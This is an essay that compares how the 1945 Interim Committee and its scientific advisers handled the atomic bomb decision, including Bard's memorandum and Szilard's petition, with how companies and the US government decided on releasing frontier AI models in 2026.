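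It is odd that this disclaimer directly follows an endorsement of military use. The Panel's conclusion went beyond technical matters, because whether an explosion would end the war depended on the Japanese government. A technical answer would have covered what a demonstration would look like from a given distance, how likely the bomb was to fail and how soon another would be ready. The four men probably gave an opinion because Stimson's Committee had asked for one, and added the last paragraph to leave the responsibility with the officials. The officials could then use the opinion as expert support. Stimson quoted the second paragraph in his *Harper's* article to show what the scientists had advised.

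The Panel had very little information, as Oppenheimer later admitted. On 18 June, two days after the Panel reported, Truman met the Joint Chiefs of Staff without the physicists present. They discussed the landing on Kyushu, a range of casualty estimates and the likely effect of a Soviet attack on Japan. The Panel needed this information to judge whether there was an "acceptable alternative".

John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, later recalled proposing at that meeting that the United States let the Japanese keep their emperor and, if that was not enough, tell them about the bomb. The minutes refer only to "certain other matters", and in another account McCloy asked why the bomb should not be used. If McCloy remembered correctly, he did propose a warning directly to Truman, but he did so as an official and without help from the Panel.

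Oppenheimer alone signed the paper, "For the Panel", so it is hard to tell how far the members agreed. Compton had made his view clear in his note on the Franck Report. Lawrence had proposed a demonstration sixteen days earlier, but the paper does not mention his proposal or explain why he changed his mind, if he did.

The advice to inform allies had wider support than anything else in the report. Harrison told Stimson that many of the scientists shared it, whether or not they agreed with Franck. The Committee also favored it, because postwar cooperation would need Soviet confidence. But it advised only that Truman mention to Stalin at Potsdam that a new weapon was coming, whereas the Panel had wanted to ask the allies for ideas in time to act on them. Truman wrote in his memoirs that on 24 July, the day before the strike order, he casually told Stalin about a weapon of unusual destructive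 force.

### Bard's memorandum

Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Committee, also had second thoughts. On 27 June he sent Stimson a one-page note, *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* (Bard, 1945). He wrote that ever since joining the programme he had felt Japan should have a warning, "say two or three days in advance of use", mainly because of America's reputation as a humanitarian nation.

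Bard also suspected that the Japanese government was looking for a way to surrender. He suggested that after the Potsdam conference, American envoys could meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast, tell them where the Soviet Union stood, give them some information about the bomb, and pass on any assurances Truman wanted to make about the emperor. He thought nobody in the country could judge whether this would work, and that "the only way to find out is to try it out".

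Bard's uncertainty was closer to what officials knew than the Panel's confidence that no demonstration would work. His hunch about Tokyo also had some support. In mid-July American codebreakers read messages in which the Japanese foreign minister sought Soviet help to end the war. Historians disagree about what these messages meant. Gar Alperovitz thinks American leaders could see that the emperor was ready to surrender if they softened their terms. Robert Maddox thinks they saw a government trying to stave off defeat, and Herbert Bix doubts that a promise about the emperor would have brought surrender. Bard's plan might well have failed, but there was little to lose by trying it. The main risk was that a warning that named the target would have exposed the aircraft and any prisoners nearby to the dangers discussed at lunch on 31 May.

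Harrison passed the memorandum to Stimson, the Committee's chairman, on 28 June. Bard probably did not meet Truman to discuss it, though accounts conflict. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, quotes a 1958 article in which Alice Kimball Smith wrote that Bard got an interview with Truman at the White House and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. In her version, Truman assured him that he had given the matter careful attention. But Barton Bernstein points out that Bard later denied meeting Truman, and that the White House appointment logs show no such visit. Although Bard was a full member of the Committee and his dissent reached its chairman, the plan did not change.

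### Szilard's petition

Szilard had less access than Bard, although the project might not have existed without him. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the letter from Einstein that alerted Roosevelt in 1939. By 1945 Groves was keeping him under surveillance. Byrnes was unsympathetic and the Franck Report had apparently been ignored, so Szilard decided to write to the President.

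In the first version of his petition, dated 3 July, Szilard asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war (*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 1945). Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it. He also sent copies to Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, and to Los Alamos. In his cover letter, he reminded his colleagues that people condemned the Germans who had failed to protest against Nazi crimes (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*).

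Szilard softened the text to win more support and never submitted the first version. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard 1945), dated 17 July, he accepted that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare". He asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Ord contrasts the Potsdam Declaration, which did not mention a new weapon, with the warning Szilard had wanted. But Szilard's final text asked for published terms, not a warning about the bomb. A defender of the bombing could therefore argue that the Declaration, which Japan did not accept, came close to meeting Szilard's condition.

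Accounts differ on the number of signatures, partly because there were several petitions. The final Chicago text has 70 names, including Szilard's. Totals of 67, 68 and 69 also circulate, but 70 is more reliable because all 70 signers are listed with their jobs. At least 67 people at Oak Ridge signed a different statement, which asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction. Another 18 signed a petition dated 13 July. Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge himself, counted about 152 signers in the archive file, taking the Chicago total as 67.

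No signatures came from Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate the petition. Gest found no evidence for the common claim that Oppenheimer banned it. But Oppenheimer sat on the Panel that was meant to carry scientists' views to Washington, and he used his influence to keep some of those views from being collected.

In July Compton also had Farrington Daniels run a secret poll at the Met Lab. Daniels (1945) explained in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that eight section chiefs had shown the questions to some of their staff, so the sample was not random. About 150 people voted. Fifteen per cent wanted whatever military use would bring surrender with the fewest losses to American forces. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose "a military demonstration in Japan", followed by a new chance to surrender before full use. Another 26 per cent preferred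 a demonstration in the United States.

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan Project's district office, added the 15 per cent and the 46 per cent and concluded that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb in a military setting. *U.S. News and World Report* later added the 46 per cent and the 26 per cent and found 72 per cent in favour of a demonstration first. The option chosen by 46 per cent was vague enough to count for either side, since "a military demonstration in Japan" could have meant bombing a naval base. But the people who chose it also wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before full use, and the Committee's plan did not include one.

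Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and on 19 July he gave the petition to Compton. Compton passed it to Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. Nichols recommended forwarding it to Truman "with the proper comments", mostly to keep the scientists using channels the Army controlled. Groves's office delivered the petition to Stimson's office on 1 August, a week after the strike order, and it went into the secret files.

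Ord instead writes that the petition went through Byrnes, "soon-to-be secretary of state", who opposed it. But Byrnes had already taken that office on 3 July, and the letters in the archive leave no step at which he could have handled the petition. Ord has probably confused it with Szilard's visit to Byrnes in the spring.

R. Gordon Arneson, the Committee's secretary, explained in a May 1946 memorandum why the petition had been filed away. He wrote that the proper authorities had already decided whether to use the bomb, and that the scientists had had "adequate opportunity" to express their views through the Panel. He had seen no useful purpose in sending the papers on, particularly as Truman was abroad at the time.

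Truman's absence is a poor excuse, because Arneson himself had just flown a draft press statement to him at Potsdam. The claim about the Panel is even weaker, because the Panel had summed up the case for a demonstration in one sentence before rejecting it, and had finished its report a month before the final petition existed. Arneson was right that the decision had already been made. Szilard did not expect to change it, and said in 1960 that he had wanted the scientists who objected to go on record.

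The Army kept the petition secret until 1958. When Szilard tried to publish it soon after the war, an officer told him that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. Two later lists in the same archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of their jobs ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Ord writes that Groves fired many of the signers. The lists make retaliation plausible, but the project was shrinking after the war, so an end date alone does not prove that someone was dismissed for signing.

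### The Panel's letter of 17 August

Two days after Japan announced its surrender, the Panel wrote to Stimson again. The physicists were still working on the research programme the Committee had requested, but they thought some general conclusions were more urgent. *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues 1945) predicted far more effective weapons, including the "super", the future hydrogen bomb. The physicists could think of no military defence that would reliably stop atomic weapons. They also could not outline a programme that would keep the United States ahead for decades, or promise that being ahead would protect it from "the most terrible destruction". They therefore told Stimson that safety depended on international arrangements to prevent war.

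Franck's group had argued most of this in June. The Panel had also stopped being modest about politics. It called its advice "unanimous and urgent" and offered to let Stimson share it with the American people.

The members disagreed at first. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eight* reproduces parts of the drafts they exchanged by telegram. Oppenheimer doubted that even much better weapons could make an essential contribution to ending war. Lawrence wanted to say that the country must stockpile bombs and could probably "retain supremacy for a number of years". The final letter mentioned neither stockpiling nor supremacy, and was closer to Oppenheimer's view. The four signed a "unanimous" letter after this disagreement, so they may also have left a disagreement out of their June report, perhaps over Lawrence's demonstration.

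Oppenheimer also asked Harrison to tell Byrnes that the scientists did not want to work on the super unless the government ordered it as national policy. Harrison passed this on, and Byrnes was unmoved. He was about to meet the Soviet foreign minister in London, and Stimson wrote in his diary on 4 September that Byrnes looked forward to having the bomb "in his pocket".

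## Who decides on deploying frontier AI, and on whose advice

### What writers on AI take from 1945

Ord wrote his history of the bomb project for people now developing AI and other powerful technologies, so his case for commissioning non-binding advice from scientists is also meant for them. He notes that the United States did something similar in the Cold War with the research institute RAND.

The Panel's report of June 1945 was already, formally, advice of this kind. It made little difference, probably because the Committee asked late and the physicists answered narrowly. Ord does say early thinking would have been especially valuable. Timing was a bigger problem in 1945 than the lack of a commission.

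He also warns against using the bomb's history as a guide, because the world is not on the brink of total war, the new technologies are not weapons, and companies may do much of the work that governments did then.

Other critics go further and object to drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz (2025) collected their objections in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw such lessons. Critics argue that AI has uses across the whole economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. They add that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, and that people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals respectable, or warn of approaches that failed, and she thinks we learn most from the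 differences when the comparison serves as a warning.

Looking for differences between the nuclear case and AI is a good way to judge proposals to copy a nuclear institution, because a difference can explain why the copy would fail. A warning from 1945, however, applies only if whatever caused the failure then is also present now. If the Committee neglected alternatives because there was a war on, we can learn little from its failure about a company in peacetime, but the warning applies rather well if it did so because its technical members had all helped run the project.

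Hatz does not discuss the Interim Committee. Ord says that it "managed the use" of the bombs, but Groves and the Target Committee did that work. Neither Hatz nor Ord compares the committee's procedure with how anyone releases an AI model.

### How companies and governments decide

In the United States, the company that builds a model normally decides when to train it, use it internally and offer it to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an unusually detailed account of such decisions in November 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks so that it could protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). It had also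 paused model launches.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule for internal deployment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Decisions about internal deployment get less outside attention than general releases, but they may matter as much if models speed up the development of their successors.

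Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay shows that a company can hold back without a government order, but it can also change its mind without asking anyone. Anthropic had listed on the stock market less than two weeks before the essay appeared, so it now has public shareholders to consider.

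The federal government's behaviour does not match its formal powers. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before public release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security argues that a compulsory scheme would have needed an existing or new statute.

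Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner still could not tell which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

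On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), a set of voluntary commitments. They promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

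Under deadlines set later, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline and release several models before its auditor reports.

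The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that agreed these dates with the companies, is the closest modern equivalent of the Interim Committee. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report's three subjects are cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force therefore sought advice at the start of its work, and on a broader question than the one the Panel answered.

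States have passed most of the American law on the subject. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers. None of these laws requires a developer to obtain a licence before release.

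### The two procedures side by side

| | The Interim Committee, 1945 | Frontier models in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question put | Officially secrecy, publicity and postwar control; in practice, how to use the bomb | For companies, when to release a model and with what safeguards; for the task force, the risks and opportunities of AI |
| Membership | Eight officials and science administrators | Company executives and boards; senior officials on the task force |
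| Expert advice | Four physicists from the bomb project | Company staff, outside evaluators and, from 31 December, auditors; the president's science advisers |
| Route for dissent | The Panel or the Army's chain of command, in secret | Internal channels, whistleblower law, the press and open letters |
| Final authority | The President, who let an existing plan go ahead | The company, unless the government steps in |

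The two cases in the first row are more alike than they look. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls deciding early in his career that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He still regards stopping as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The Committee also spent its time on how to use the bomb. But Amodei gives his reasons in public, where people can dispute them, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The Committee never set out a case for using the bomb that anyone could have disputed.

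The task force's brief may be narrower than its title suggests, because it is also supposed to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Its advisers can describe dangers freely, but with that aim the task force may find it awkward to recommend strict limits on releases.

Expert advice has changed more since 1945. All four physicists on the Panel worked on the bomb project, whereas Amodei says Anthropic has begun to use embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. These evaluators may learn things that a visiting auditor would miss, but they still depend on the company for access.

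Dissent spreads much more easily than it did in 1945. The Army kept Szilard's petition secret for thirteen years. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by contrast, links to a post about an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies. But critics may still go unheeded, as Bard did, and publicity does not give them any say in a company's decision.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

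The most revealing case so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The public version of its successor, Mythos 5, was called Claude Fable 5. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department placed Mythos and Fable under export controls, which restrict sending technology abroad. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a ban on foreigners using Fable, while the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* states that it removed the public's access altogether. Both descriptions could be right if Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreign users. The models returned on 1 July.

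In this case, officials faced the question of whether people should have the technology at all, which the Committee never discussed. But they faced it only after Fable's release, and the public still does not know which experts they consulted or what standard they applied.

Commentators disagree about the motive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not very frightened by the model and were continuing a feud with Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, which is highly critical of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate. Without a published explanation, it is hard to choose between these accounts, because Mythos's abilities make the security explanation credible and the feud was also real.

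Critics could at least object while the decision could still change. According to Transformer, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The writer objected to the procedure, calling it "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

The action also changed what other companies did. On 26 June, two weeks after seeing what happened to a competitor, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. It did so at the government's request, without a formal order. OpenAI said that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The last row of the table therefore understates the government's power, because companies had good reason by July to act as if officials could veto releases,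 even though the order gave them no such power.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the government feuded over who may set limits on a technology once the armed forces want it. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

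The Panel's physicists said they had no proprietary rights over atomic energy and no special competence in its politics. The weapon they were working on belonged to the government, so they could withhold only their labour. Anthropic, by contrast, owns its models and can refuse to sell them on terms it dislikes.

The government argues that the armed forces cannot rely on a supplier that can alter its product. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A defender of the government could add that voters choose the people who command the armed forces, and that a company's executives should not overrule them on lawful uses.

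In August a federal court in California also sided with Anthropic, finding that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost. Its supporters can also argue that if a government punishes suppliers for stating limits, they will tell it less about what their products cannot safely do.

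The two limits that Anthropic wanted rest on different grounds. Its engineers probably know better than anyone whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. The Panel could have given this kind of technical advice about the bomb but mostly did not. A developer has no special competence on the surveillance of citizens, just as the physicists claimed none in politics, and its position on that limit is the same as that of any business that refuses a contract on principle.

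### Where the comparison is weak

Who owns the technology matters most to how decisions about it are made. In 1945 the government owned the bomb, and only the government could use it. Today a company usually proposes releasing an AI system and officials can try to stop it, so each may catch the other's mistakes. The Interim Committee had no counterpart to catch its mistakes. But a company that delays a release may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, whereas the United States in 1945 had no rival about to drop an atomic bomb first.

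Releases also come every few months, so people can learn from one before deciding on the next. The bombing of Japan allowed very little of this because a single order covered both cities. However, after repeated releases without a disaster, officials may start to treat approval as a formality, even though earlier successes are weak evidence about a much more capable model.

The purpose of the technology makes a bigger moral difference. The Committee recommended an attack that would certainly kill many people. A company releasing a model usually expects to do good, and the harm is a risk it hopes to avoid. Holding a model back also has drawbacks, such as slower medical research. So it would be unreasonable to demand as much justification for an ordinary release as for bombing a city. The difference is smaller if a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, because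 a small chance of very large harm can outweigh a great deal of everyday usefulness.

Some releases are also reversible. Anthropic's models run on computers that the company controls or rents, so they could become unavailable in June and return within three weeks. Withdrawing a model prevents further use, though it does not undo what people have already done with it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, anyone can copy and run it. The developer then loses control, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Because it cannot be reversed, publishing weights resembles the bombing more closely than a normal product launch does. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect without anyone deciding to release them, which is one reason to take Anthropic's delay for security seriously.

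### Small expert bodies

There are good reasons to leave some of these decisions to a few well-informed people. A government that learns of a dangerous flaw in a public model may have only days to act, and a legislature cannot work that fast. Some of the evidence has to stay secret, because a full account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. A small body under the president also answers to voters through him, unlike company executives. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

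The record of 1945 counts against relying too much on secrecy. Secrecy did not stop Soviet spies, and it helped Groves keep quiet about the aiming plan. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, similarly argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberation.

Accountability to a president is also weaker if voters cannot see what he is doing. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model, or holding up a release while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. These abuses are hypothetical, but an unpublished framework would make them hard to detect. The James Madison Institute argues that when only the government's approval stands between a company and its revenue, officials can extract concessions unrelated to safety. People in the industry can also influence officials.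 The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

The Center for American Progress proposes letting a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This would keep most of the speed of a small body. It would not protect every secret, and a court might struggle to judge technical evidence quickly. But officials would have to write down their reasons while the decision could still be reversed, and someone outside the group would read them.
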